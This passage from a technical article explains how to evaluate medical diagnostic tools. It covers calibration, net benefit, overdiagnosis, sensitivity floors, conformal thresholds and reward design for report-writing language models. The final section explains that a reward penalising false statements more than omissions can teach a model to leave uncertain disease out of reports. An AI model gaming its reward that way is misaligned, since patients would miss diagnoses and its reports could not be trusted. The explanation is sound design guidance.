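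The case for moving the threshold rests mainly on studies of balanced training data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. The study balanced the training data by discarding records of women with benign tumours, by duplicating records of women with malignant ones, and by SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. None of these methods improved the AUROC, which stayed at 0.79 to 0.80.

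| Training data | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 29–31% | 96% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Original | 19% | 69–75% | 74–78% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Balanced | 50% | 69–75% | 74–78% | −1.32 to −1.50 |

Moving the threshold found about as many cancers as balancing the data did, without distorting the predicted risks. The models trained on balanced data had a calibration intercept near −1.4 instead of the ideal zero, so their predicted odds were about four times too high. A woman with a true risk of 10% would have received an estimate of about 30%. At thresholds of 30% or more, using these models was worse than treating nobody.

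The distortion is about as large as the algebra predicts. Balancing these data multiplies the odds of cancer by about 4.2, which should lower the intercept by about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4.2. In simulations where 1% of patients had the disease, balancing multiplies the odds by 99, which should lower the intercept by 4.6, and the intercept was −4.5 or lower. Because the error is so predictable, it is easy to correct. In the simulations, a simple recalibration brought the typical intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

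*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average and worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, one model's Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.184 when the researchers discarded healthy people. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038.

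The one exception was a model predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Discarding normal readings raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, so changing the training data can sometimes improve the ranking, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

Recalibration may not always repair the damage. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets and found that SMOTE added only 0.009 to the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Discarding healthy cases increased that gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset. One recalibration step reduced the gap by up to 66%, with almost no loss in how well the models ranked cases by risk. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites simulations from 2025 in which recalibration could not always repair the models. The review also found that none of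 the 71 empirical studies it examined had reported calibration.

Differences between the methods may explain this. A plain weight multiplies the odds by a known number, so developers can reverse it by dividing by that number. Liu found that a correction of this kind, based only on the change in prevalence, also repairs models trained after discarding healthy cases. It does not work for SMOTE, because the artificial patients change the pattern of test results among the sick as well as the number of sick patients. Most of this evidence comes from resampling, so it is weaker evidence against using a chosen weight, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not test.

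For a system that produces risk estimates, the better default is to train on the original data, check calibration and then set the threshold. A clinic can then change the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms without retraining, and a doctor can adjust it for one patient, as Creel and colleagues want. Weighting makes sense for systems that output only a decision and for very simple models.

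### Net benefit

A hospital also needs a score that uses the exchange rate when it compares finished tools. Vickers and Elkin proposed one, called net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For N people and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = (sick people found / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t).

The last factor is 1 divided by the exchange rate, so at a 5% threshold each false alarm cancels one nineteenth of a case found. Per 10,000 people, Tool A scores 90 − 495/19, or about 64, and Tool B scores 50 − 40/19, or about 48. Tool A is worth as much as a test that finds 64 sick people and raises no false alarms.

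| Threshold | Exchange rate | Tool A | Tool B | Call nobody ill | Call everyone ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 80 | 49 | 0 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 64 | 48 | 0 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | 35 | 46 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −34 | 40 | 0 | −2,375 |

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Calling nobody ill always scores zero, and calling 100 people ill at random scores about −4 at a 5% threshold. Net benefit therefore does not reward these strategies, which ignore the patient. At a 20% threshold, Tool A does more harm than having no tool.

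Net benefit also partly avoids the problem of unchecked negatives, because its formula does not include missed cases. If two tools examine the same people, the one that finds 40 more sick people must miss 40 fewer. A hospital can therefore compare the tools by checking only the people that at least one of them flags. The hospital still cannot tell how many sick people both tools missed.

Critics say the exchange rate makes the score arbitrary. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the gain from a correct positive and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a predicted risk of 40% without some idea of whether 40% is high. A plain error count also uses an exchange rate, which it sets at 1. If people cannot agree on one rate, a hospital can compare the tools over a range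 of rates or set a minimum sensitivity instead, as the next section explains.

The range of thresholds needs to be set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a company selling Tool B could pick 10% to 20% and truthfully report that its tool wins at every threshold in that range.

Researchers also disagree about whether to average over thresholds. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* favours net benefit at clinically chosen thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is a weighted average of rescaled net benefit over all possible cost ratios, and proposes averaging only over the relevant ones. That is an improvement, but an average can still hide differences between thresholds. Averaged evenly over thresholds from 5% to 20%, Tool B scores 44 and Tool A 18, yet anyone with a threshold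 below 8% should prefer A.

The figures in different rows are also hard to compare. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the method fixes the value of a case found at 1 and changes the penalty for a false alarm with the threshold. Tool A classifies everyone the same way at 5% and 10%, so its fall from 64 to 35 reflects a change in the weight given to false alarms.

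Net benefit also leaves out the burden of the test unless someone adds it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If Tool A needed an extra blood sample and the answer was 500, the hospital would subtract 20 per 10,000 from A's score. That would lower it to 44, below Tool B's score.

They see little need for significance tests when a hospital is choosing between two systems. Similarly, someone hurrying home should take a bus route that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This reasoning applies when both options are equally available. A hospital that would have to replace a working system has good reason to ask for more data first.

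### When the weight is too high

Setting the weight too high causes the opposite of Tool B's failure. The table below uses the earlier bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.92, again with 100 sick people among 10,000. The true exchange rate is 19 in every row, and only the weight used in training changes. The system calls a person ill when the learned risk is above 50%.

| Weight | Sick people found | False alarms | Harm |
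|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every error counts the same) | 10 | 5 | 1,720 |
| 19 (the true rate) | 57 | 336 | 1,150 |
| 99 (balanced data) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,870 |
| 361 (the rate applied twice) | 95 | 3,584 | 3,680 |

Calling nobody ill would do 1,900 units of harm. Balancing the data does only slightly less harm than that. It does more harm than counting every error equally, even though it finds eight times as many sick people.

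The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to apply the exchange rate twice. One engineer weights the loss by 19, and another, told that the exchange rate is 19, lowers the threshold to 5%. Together they set a rate of 19 × 19, or 361, and the system flags more than a third of everyone tested. A team can prevent this by recording the true risk at which the finished system starts to flag people.

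### When finding less disease is right

Even a correct exchange rate can mislead if some of the disease is harmless. Overdiagnosis means finding disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike a false alarm, the reference test confirms this disease, so detecting it raises both sensitivity and net benefit.

The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea. The national cancer screening programme that began in 1999 did not cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans became widespread. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients from the national registry.

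| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100,000 people | 6.4 | 40.7 |
| Share found by screening | 15% | 56% |
| Median tumour size | 18 mm | 8 mm |

Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase in thyroid cancer in South Korea. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, put the peak at 63.4 per 100,000 in 2012, ten times the 1999 rate.

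Deaths did not follow the same pattern. MinnPost (2014) quotes Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote an analysis of the Korean figures, as arguing that if screening were saving lives, the death rate would have fallen or risen more slowly, but it had stayed flat. Oh and colleagues did find a decline, starting in 2002 for men and 2004 for women. A defender of screening could cite this decline, but it began before most of the increase in diagnoses, and *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) found no effect of screening on deaths.

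Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. Surgeons removed all or part of the thyroid in 90% of them, and doctors prescribed replacement hormone to 92% for more than 90 days.

Overdiagnosis can reverse the choice between Tools A and B. Suppose that 30 of the 40 extra sick people whom A finds have disease that would never have harmed them, and count each of these as a false alarm. Tool A then finds 10 more people who need treatment but raises 485 more false alarms, or about 49 for each of those people. At an exchange rate of 20, B is now the better tool, as it would be whenever more than about 41% of the extra cases were harmless. Counting an overdiagnosis as a false alarm may still understate A's harm, because an overdiagnosed patient may have an operation, while many false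 alarms end after a second test.

A tool can therefore find less disease without reward hacking. Its developers can defend it by showing that the disease it leaves out is mostly harmless, but they cannot show this with a lower count of diagnoses.

New thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea later fell from 91.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015, by the measure that Kim and colleagues used. Oh and colleagues point out that the decline began before the public debate about overdiagnosis in 2014, and suggest that new guidelines on examining thyroid nodules may have started the decline.

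Kim and colleagues also found that 0.76 per 1,000 patients diagnosed in 2013 died of thyroid cancer each year, compared with 2.70 per 1,000 of those diagnosed in 2018. They ask whether doctors have begun to overlook high-risk cancers.

That rate counts deaths per diagnosed patient, so it rises when doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, even if the number of deaths stays the same. A 45% fall in diagnoses alone would multiply the rate by about 1.8, but it rose by a factor of about 3.6. Shorter follow-up could explain some of the rest, because patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years and the most aggressive cancers kill early. Earlier studies found that deaths across the whole population kept falling after diagnoses dropped. A hospital that raises its threshold to reduce overdiagnosis should count deaths and advanced cancers among everyone it tested, including the people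 it cleared.

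## Requiring a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity together

People who disagree about how many false alarms a missed case is worth may still agree that a system must find at least 85% of sick patients. A hospital can then set the objective as minimizing false alarms while keeping sensitivity at or above 85%. Tool B fails this requirement, however few false alarms it raises, because it finds only 50% of sick patients. Requiring a minimum specificity as well prevents a system from meeting the sensitivity requirement by flagging everyone.

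### Why two floors rule out guessing

Suppose a strategy flags a share q of all people without using any information about them. It flags the sick and the healthy equally often, so its sensitivity is q and its specificity is 1 − q, which always add up to 100%. If the required minimum sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%, no such strategy can meet both.

| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Floor of 85% sensitivity | Floor of 90% specificity |
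|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% | 95% | Met | Met |
| Tool B | 50% | 99.6% | Broken | Met |
| Everyone healthy | 0% | 100% | Broken | Met |
| Everyone ill | 100% | 0% | Met | Broken |
| 1% of people ill, at random | 1% | 99% | Broken | Met |
| Half of people ill, at random | 50% | 50% | Broken | Broken |

Refusing hard cases doesn't help a system meet the two minimums either, provided testers count refused patients as cleared when nobody will follow them up. The minimums should add up to much more than 100%. Minimums of 85% and 20% would exclude guessing but accept a tool that is barely better.

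A system also tends to end up running at the floor set for it. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) considers a developer who maximises positive predictive value subject to a minimum sensitivity. Flagging fewer people is the easy way to improve that score, as it is with a false-alarm count, so the optimiser lowers sensitivity to the minimum. With a floor of 85%, an engineer could improve Tool A's score by clearing a random eighth of the middle-risk group, which would remove 57 false alarms and miss 5 more sick people. A hospital should therefore set the floor at a sensitivity it would be content to have, rather than at a minimum it expects the system to exceed.

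### Setting the threshold on sick patients the model has not seen

The simplest way to meet a sensitivity floor is to adjust the decision threshold without changing the model. Developers keep some sick patients' data out of training, then run the finished model on it. For a floor of 95%, they set the threshold just low enough to flag 95% of these patients.

A threshold set so that sensitivity just meets the minimum in one sample will miss that minimum in future patients about half the time, because it is as likely to be too high for them as too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that the observed rate of the more serious error was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which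 averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

Their remedy belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which takes its name from a theory of hypothesis testing. It limits the more serious error and then minimises the other one. Suppose a threshold misses m of n held-out sick patients, and the floor allows a miss rate of α. The chance that the true miss rate is above α is at most

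Σ (from j = 0 to m) of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j patients out of n. This is the probability that a system with a miss rate of exactly α would miss m or fewer. The algorithm picks the highest threshold that keeps this chance at or below a chosen limit, usually 5%. It works with any model that gives scores, and it doesn't require the scores to be calibrated.

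If no held-out sick patient falls below the threshold, the sum reduces to (1 − α)^n. For a 95% floor, 0.95^n first drops below 5% at n = 59, so fewer than 59 sick patients are too few to guarantee the floor at any threshold. The table shows how many sick patients are needed when the threshold misses some.

| Sick patients missed in the sample | Sick patients needed, 90% floor | Sick patients needed, 95% floor | People to test at 1% prevalence, 95% floor |
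|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 6 | 116 | 234 | 23,400 |

(The discussion by Tong and colleagues gives 45 as the smallest sample for a 90% floor, but their own formula gives 29. The 45 belongs to a 95% floor with 90% confidence.)

The same numbers apply when a hospital tests a finished product whose threshold is fixed. The smallest sample is often a bad choice for this test, because a good tool will probably fail. A tool with a true sensitivity of 98% has a 30% chance of finding all 59 sick patients. With 234 sick patients and up to six misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 81%.

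Many studies have far fewer sick patients than this. *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes* had only nine people with tuberculosis. The AI that read their chest X-rays assessed eight of them and detected three, a sensitivity of 37.5%, with a 95% interval from 8.5% to 75.5%. That interval is low enough to reject a floor of 90%, but it gives almost no evidence on whether the AI meets a floor of 60%. The same study measured specificity on 529 people without tuberculosis, to within about two percentage points either way, so a study can be large overall and still have too few sick patients to test the sensitivity floor.

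Tong and colleagues also tried their method on 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, 176 of them from high-risk patients. The method usually kept the share of high-risk samples called low-risk under the chosen limit, but it called more low-risk samples high-risk. The main limitation they list is that the held-out patients in each class must be independent and drawn from the same population as future patients.

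### A weaker guarantee that needs fewer patients

Conformal risk control offers a cheaper promise. It limits the miss rate on average, over all the samples of patients that developers might have happened to use. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024), which applies it to lung scans, sets out the rule. When the loss is simply whether the system misses a sick patient, the rule picks the highest threshold for which

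(missed patients + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Conformal prediction adds one imaginary missed patient to the sample to correct for chance. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the smallest usable sample as 1/α − 1, where α is the maximum allowed miss rate. For a minimum sensitivity of 95%, that is 19 sick patients instead of 59.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. With 19 patients and no misses, the expected sensitivity is 95%, but there is a 38% chance that the tool a hospital receives falls below that. *Tightening Control in Neyman-Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) calls a guarantee about the average tool control in expectation, and a guarantee that an individual tool will probably meet the target control in probability. The second is more useful to a hospital that buys one system.

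*OraRefer* (Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same model, which is used to select patients for referral from smartphone photographs of the mouth. The 714 patients came from a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka, and 381 of them had oral cancer or a disorder that can precede it. The required minimum was 90%, and each threshold was based on 60 to 62 sick patients. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

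| Guarantee | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% floor met with 95% confidence | 95.0% | 61.0% | 19 of 381 | 130 of 333 |
| 90% floor met on average | 90.6% | 79.3% | 36 of 381 | 69 of 333 |

With 61 sick patients, the first rule allows only two to fall below the threshold, while the second allows five. The stricter first rule therefore found 17 more sick patients and raised 61 more false alarms. Most of that difference would disappear with a larger sample, because the stricter rule leaves a margin for chance that shrinks as the number of sick patients grows.

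Developers can also apply conformal risk control to parts of an image. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) used it to limit the share of each bowel polyp that a model failed to outline. With a limit of 10% and a threshold set on 1,000 images, the model missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. But an average of 10% could mean that the model misses the edge of every polyp, which hardly matters, or misses one polyp in ten completely. Developers should therefore define the minimum sensitivity for diagnosis by the share of patients or lesions detected rather than the share of pixels.

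### Building the floor into training

Moving a threshold can't change how a model ranks patients, and the best ranking for accuracy may not be the best one when sensitivity must be at least 95%. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2016) illustrates this with two classifiers. When each threshold is set low enough to find 95% of the positive cases, one classifier has a precision of 50% and the other has a precision of about 65%. For every 95 sick people found, the second would raise about 51 false alarms instead of 95.

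To find the second classifier, developers train with the sensitivity floor in place, usually with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty on missed cases. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the model to reduce false alarms plus the penalty times missed cases. The second raises the penalty if sensitivity is below the floor and lowers it if sensitivity is above.

To illustrate the steps with the three-group model, suppose the minimum sensitivity is 85%, and the penalty starts at zero and changes by 0.1 false alarms for each percentage point between sensitivity and that minimum.

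| Round | Penalty for a missed case, in false alarms | Groups flagged | Sensitivity | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0% | +8.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | High | 50% | +3.5 |
| 3 | 12.0 | High and middle | 90% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 11.5 | High and middle | 90% | −0.5 |
| 5 | 11.0 | High | 50% | +3.5 |

The penalty rises for as long as sensitivity is below the minimum, so training cannot settle on Tool B. The penalty then hovers around 11.4, the point at which flagging the middle group becomes worthwhile. It never settles in this example because the crude model can reach a sensitivity of 50% or 90% but nothing in between. A model with finer scores would settle close to 85%.

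A minimum sensitivity is hard to enforce during training because neural networks learn by following slopes, while sensitivity counts yes-or-no decisions and so changes in jumps. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) treats training as a game between two players. One adjusts the model using a smooth approximation of sensitivity, and the other uses the real count to check whether the model meets the minimum and sets the penalty accordingly.

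A developer could instead try many fixed penalties and keep one that meets the floor. *Position* (2025) compared fixed and adjustable penalties on a small classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. It tried 20 values as fixed penalties and the same 20 as step sizes for an adjustable penalty. The adjustable penalty hit the target for 15 of the 20. One fixed penalty overshot to 75%, and the other 19 produced models that ignored either the requirement or the task. The task was artificial, but the problem is familiar from tuning class weights by hand.

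Medical versions have begun to appear. Qiu, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *Primal-Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees*, predict dangerously low blood sugar from continuous glucose readings. At each reading, their system can warn, give the all-clear or wait for more data. They maximise specificity subject to a minimum sensitivity and a maximum penalty for waiting, with a separate multiplier for each constraint. Without the limit on waiting, a system could improve both sensitivity and specificity by delaying its warning until it was useless. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) built conformal risk control into the training of a model that outlines polyps, which lowered the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average while holding the miss rate at its limit.

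A model that meets a required minimum on its training data may not meet it on new patients. Developers who train a model to meet such a minimum still need to set the final threshold using sick patients held out from training.

### The eye-screening trial

The best-known medical AI trial to require both a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity for success tested IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. The system looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives its result without a doctor reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which the manufacturer funded and which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. A separate reading centre examined better photographs of the same eyes for comparison. An outside company locked the software before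 the trial began, so nobody could move the threshold after seeing results.

| | Result (95% interval) | Stated endpoint | Value the statistical test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The trial formally tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, although accounts of it usually give the floors as 85% and 82.5%. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above 82.5%, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, to 81.8%. The system found 173 of the 198 people with the disease. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least that many about one time in five. The trial therefore gives good evidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but weaker evidence that it is above 85%. A contract that mentions a floor should say whether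 the measured figure or the lower end of its confidence interval must exceed it.

Abràmoff and colleagues reported how patients left out of the sensitivity calculation could have changed the result. Forty people had no completed reference reading. If all those readings had contradicted the AI, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%. The AI also gave no result for 33 people because their images were poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting all 10 as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%, while counting them as detected because they would be referred to a specialist would raise it to 88%.

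In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found on average 33%, 34% or 73% of the same kind of disease, depending on the study. The trial's minimum sensitivity of 75% was demanding by that standard, even though it would have let the system miss a quarter of the people with the disease.

### The World Health Organization's tuberculosis targets

WHO publishes accuracy targets for manufacturers of new tuberculosis tests. Its 2014 targets for a triage test, which decides who needs a confirmatory test, set a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* still cites these figures. The ideal was 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, according to *Study Guidance for TB Triage Tests* (2019). WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced the single pair of minimums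 with three pairs.

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Ideal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate test used alone | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| Sensitive test followed by a second screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| Cheap, specific test for places with little health care | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

The figures come from two goals WHO set for screening. The whole process, including the confirmatory test, should find at least 60% of tuberculosis in the population. About 5% of the people sent for confirmation should have the disease, because researchers have evaluated the confirmatory tests in groups with about that prevalence. Modellers fixed either sensitivity or specificity and calculated the value needed for the other. For example, at 1% prevalence, a test with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 83% to reach the 5% goal. At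 the published minimum specificity of 80%, 4.3% of the people sent for confirmation would have the disease.

The third pair allows a test to miss up to 40% of cases, and WHO relaxed its own 60% requirement to 50% to accommodate it. The reasoning is that a cheap test can reach people whom nobody tests now. Finding less disease per person tested can be defensible when someone has stated the reason and set a limit. Tool B, at 50% sensitivity, would fall short of even this pair's 60% minimum.

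Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) show what meeting the targets involves in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda with portable X-rays and an AI called qXR, which scores each image from 0 to 1. For most of the study, people who scored at least 0.1 gave sputum for a laboratory test. Nobody tested the 83% who scored lower, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of them were ill.

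| Threshold | Specificity | Sensitivity if 0.1% of low scorers are ill | Sensitivity if 0.3% of low scorers are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the manufacturer's) | 94.8% | 79.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.1 | about 84% | 89.9% | 74.5% |

At the manufacturer's threshold, the AI's sensitivity is well below WHO's 90% minimum under either assumption about the disease rate among people with clear X-rays. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises sensitivity to about the minimum if that rate is 0.1%, but leaves it far below if the rate is 0.3%. Sung and colleagues had some support for 0.1% from a separate Ugandan study that tested everyone, whereas 0.3% is the estimated rate for the whole country and so is probably too high for people with clear X-rays. Even so, whether the AI meets the minimum depends on how many people had the disease in a group that nobody checked.

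### Comparing false alarms at a fixed sensitivity

Researchers can also use a minimum sensitivity to compare two models without rewarding either for missing more disease. They set each model's threshold so that both find the same share of disease, and then count each model's false alarms.

*External test of a deep learning algorithm* (2025) compared a new AI with PanCan, an established risk calculator, on 129 cancerous and 2,086 benign lung nodules (spots on lung scans) from European screening programmes. With both thresholds set to catch every cancer that doctors diagnosed within a year, the AI classed 68.1% of the benign nodules as low risk, while PanCan classed 47.4% as low risk. The AI therefore produced 39.4% fewer false positives than PanCan, roughly 670 compared with 1,100.

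A reduction in false alarms means much more when reported this way than when reported alone. But for each model, the threshold for 100% sensitivity depends on a single nodule, the cancer that the model scored lowest, so one additional difficult cancer could change the comparison a great deal. Finding every cancer in the sample also doesn't prove that the AI would find every cancer in other patients. Even if all 129 cancers fell within the one-year limit, researchers could be 95% confident only that true sensitivity was above 97.7%. In a statement from RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study, the researcher Antonissen said that the AI needs testing on new patients before doctors rely on it.

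### The exchange rate inside a floor

Supporters of minimum sensitivity and specificity requirements argue that some harms can't be given a numerical weight. *Tightening Control in Neyman-Pearson Linear Classification* gives anxiety and pain as examples and concludes that expected cost is unsuitable or unworkable as a measure for screening and diagnosis. A panel might also find it much easier to agree on a minimum sensitivity of 90% than on how many biopsies equal one missed cancer.

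A floor on sensitivity still implies an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. Qiu and colleagues point out that, for any fixed multipliers, their constrained problem amounts to minimising a weighted sum of false positives, false negatives and monitoring cost. When training settles on a penalty that just meets the floor, that penalty sets the exchange rate. In their notation, one false negative counts as much as b × (1 − p)/p false positives, where b is the multiplier on sensitivity and p is prevalence. The factor (1 − p)/p is 9 at 10% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%, so the same floor can imply very different weights on a missed case.

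The table shows how many extra false alarms come with finding the last sick person needed to reach the minimum sensitivity. It uses the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.92.

| Sensitivity floor | Specificity | Exchange rate at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 7 | 73 | 740 |
| 90% | 76% | 16 | 175 | 1,770 |
| 95% | 63% | 33 | 360 | 3,640 |
| 99% | 37% | 127 | 1,400 | 14,100 |

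A sensitivity floor of 90% that looks reasonable in a clinic where one patient in ten is ill means accepting 1,770 false alarms to find one more ill person in a population where one in a thousand is ill. That would be absurd if each false alarm led to a biopsy. The number can be large in real data too. Among the people in Uganda who scored between 0.1 and 0.2, 17 of 2,166 tested positive, so reaching WHO's floor meant about 126 unneeded sputum tests for each extra case. Few people who read "90% sensitivity" would guess that figure, though it may well be worth accepting for a cheap test and an infectious, curable disease.

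Fixed error weights have the opposite weakness, because they let sensitivity fall when the disease is rare. If a missed case always counts as 19 false alarms, the same model finds 91% of the sick at 10% prevalence, 57% at 1% and 16% at 0.1%. Total harm is as low as the model can make it at each prevalence. But where prevalence is 0.1%, a sick person might still object that a test that finds one patient in six is too insensitive to be useful, and a hospital might decide not to offer it.

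Both methods still require judgement, so a hospital does better to use each to check the other. It can choose a floor, calculate the exchange rate at its own prevalence, and ask the people who set the floor whether they accept that rate. If they don't, either the floor is wrong or the model is too weak for the job. Where prevalence differs a lot between clinics, a single national floor needs this check at each clinic.

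### How a system can meet its floors and still miss serious disease

A tool that meets the minimum sensitivity in a test has met it only for the mix of sick people tested. Suppose Tool B finds every advanced tumour and no early ones, and half of the 100 sick people have advanced tumours. Its sensitivity is 50%. If testers collect their sick cases from a cancer ward, where 90% of tumours are advanced, they will measure a sensitivity of 90% and Tool B will pass.

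Milder versions of this happen in good studies. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, recruiters sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes because they needed more sick participants. This effort supplied 101 of the trial's 198 sick participants. The analysis corrected specificity for this but not sensitivity. The system found 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease and 136 of the other 160, or 85%, so a larger share of severe cases would have raised overall sensitivity. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to 87% in the trial partly to better reference photographs and less selective recruitment. A hospital can guard against easy cases by specifying in advance how many of the sick people in the test must have early disease.

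A system can also meet its minimum sensitivity by finding mostly harmless or minor disease, because sensitivity counts every sick person equally. The minimum in *OraRefer* covered cancer and precancerous disorders together. Only 61 of the 381 sick patients had cancer, and a 90% minimum allows 38 misses, all of which could have been cancers. The system actually missed three of the 61. A separate minimum for cancer would limit missed cancers directly, but each threshold was based on only 8 to 12 cancer patients, and confirming 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence takes at least 29. An overall minimum can similarly hide a failure in one group of patients.

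Some floors are too high for any available tool to meet. At 0.1% prevalence, a tuberculosis test with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of 98.3% for 5% of the people it flagged to be ill. WHO reports that no test it modelled, alone or followed by a second test, could meet its requirements at that prevalence. Under the bell-curve model, WHO's ideal of 95% for both measures requires an AUROC of about 0.99. When a system is trained toward a pair of floors it can't meet, the penalties for missed cases and for false alarms both keep rising, and the system swings between flagging too many people and too few instead of settling close to both floors.

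A hospital in that position can openly lower one of the minimums, add a second test, or let the system leave some patients undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) takes the third approach. With high probability, its method limits both error rates at once among the people who get a definite answer. The undecided patients then need a doctor. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) argues that hospitals should watch for sick patients whom the system releases without anyone attending to them. It adds that hospitals should count urgent flags, as well as undecided cases, as work for doctors.

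Mukherjee and colleagues tested a three-way version of their mouth-screening system. It referred 29% of patients directly, sent the 39% it was undecided about to a clinician for review, and returned 32% to routine care. That last group included 5.1% of all the sick patients. The simple threshold with the high-confidence guarantee had referred 69% of patients and missed 5.0% of the sick. The three-way version therefore left almost as many patients needing a professional's attention (68%), but it identified the clearest cases among them.

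## Designing rewards for language models that diagnose or write reports

A language model that writes a radiology report usually gives no risk estimate, so developers have no threshold to adjust. They can still influence which findings it mentions by choosing the reward used in training, but a badly chosen reward can teach it to leave disease out of the report.

### How a score for each answer trains a model

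A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several answers, often 8 or 16, and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This stage doesn't give the model a correct answer to copy, so it learns whatever raises the score. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

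Tools A and B had to classify each person as ill or healthy, but a report can leave a finding out. If the reward penalises false statements more than omissions, a model can avoid the larger penalty by not mentioning uncertain findings.

### What precision and recall rewards teach

Suppose a scan has five possible findings, with probabilities of 95%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. A precision reward is the share of listed findings that are present. A recall reward is the share of present findings that are listed. The table gives the average reward for listing the most likely findings first. The last column shows a points reward, which adds 2 for each true finding listed and subtracts 1 for each false one. The recall and F1 columns assume the findings occur independently.

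| Findings listed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 3.95 |
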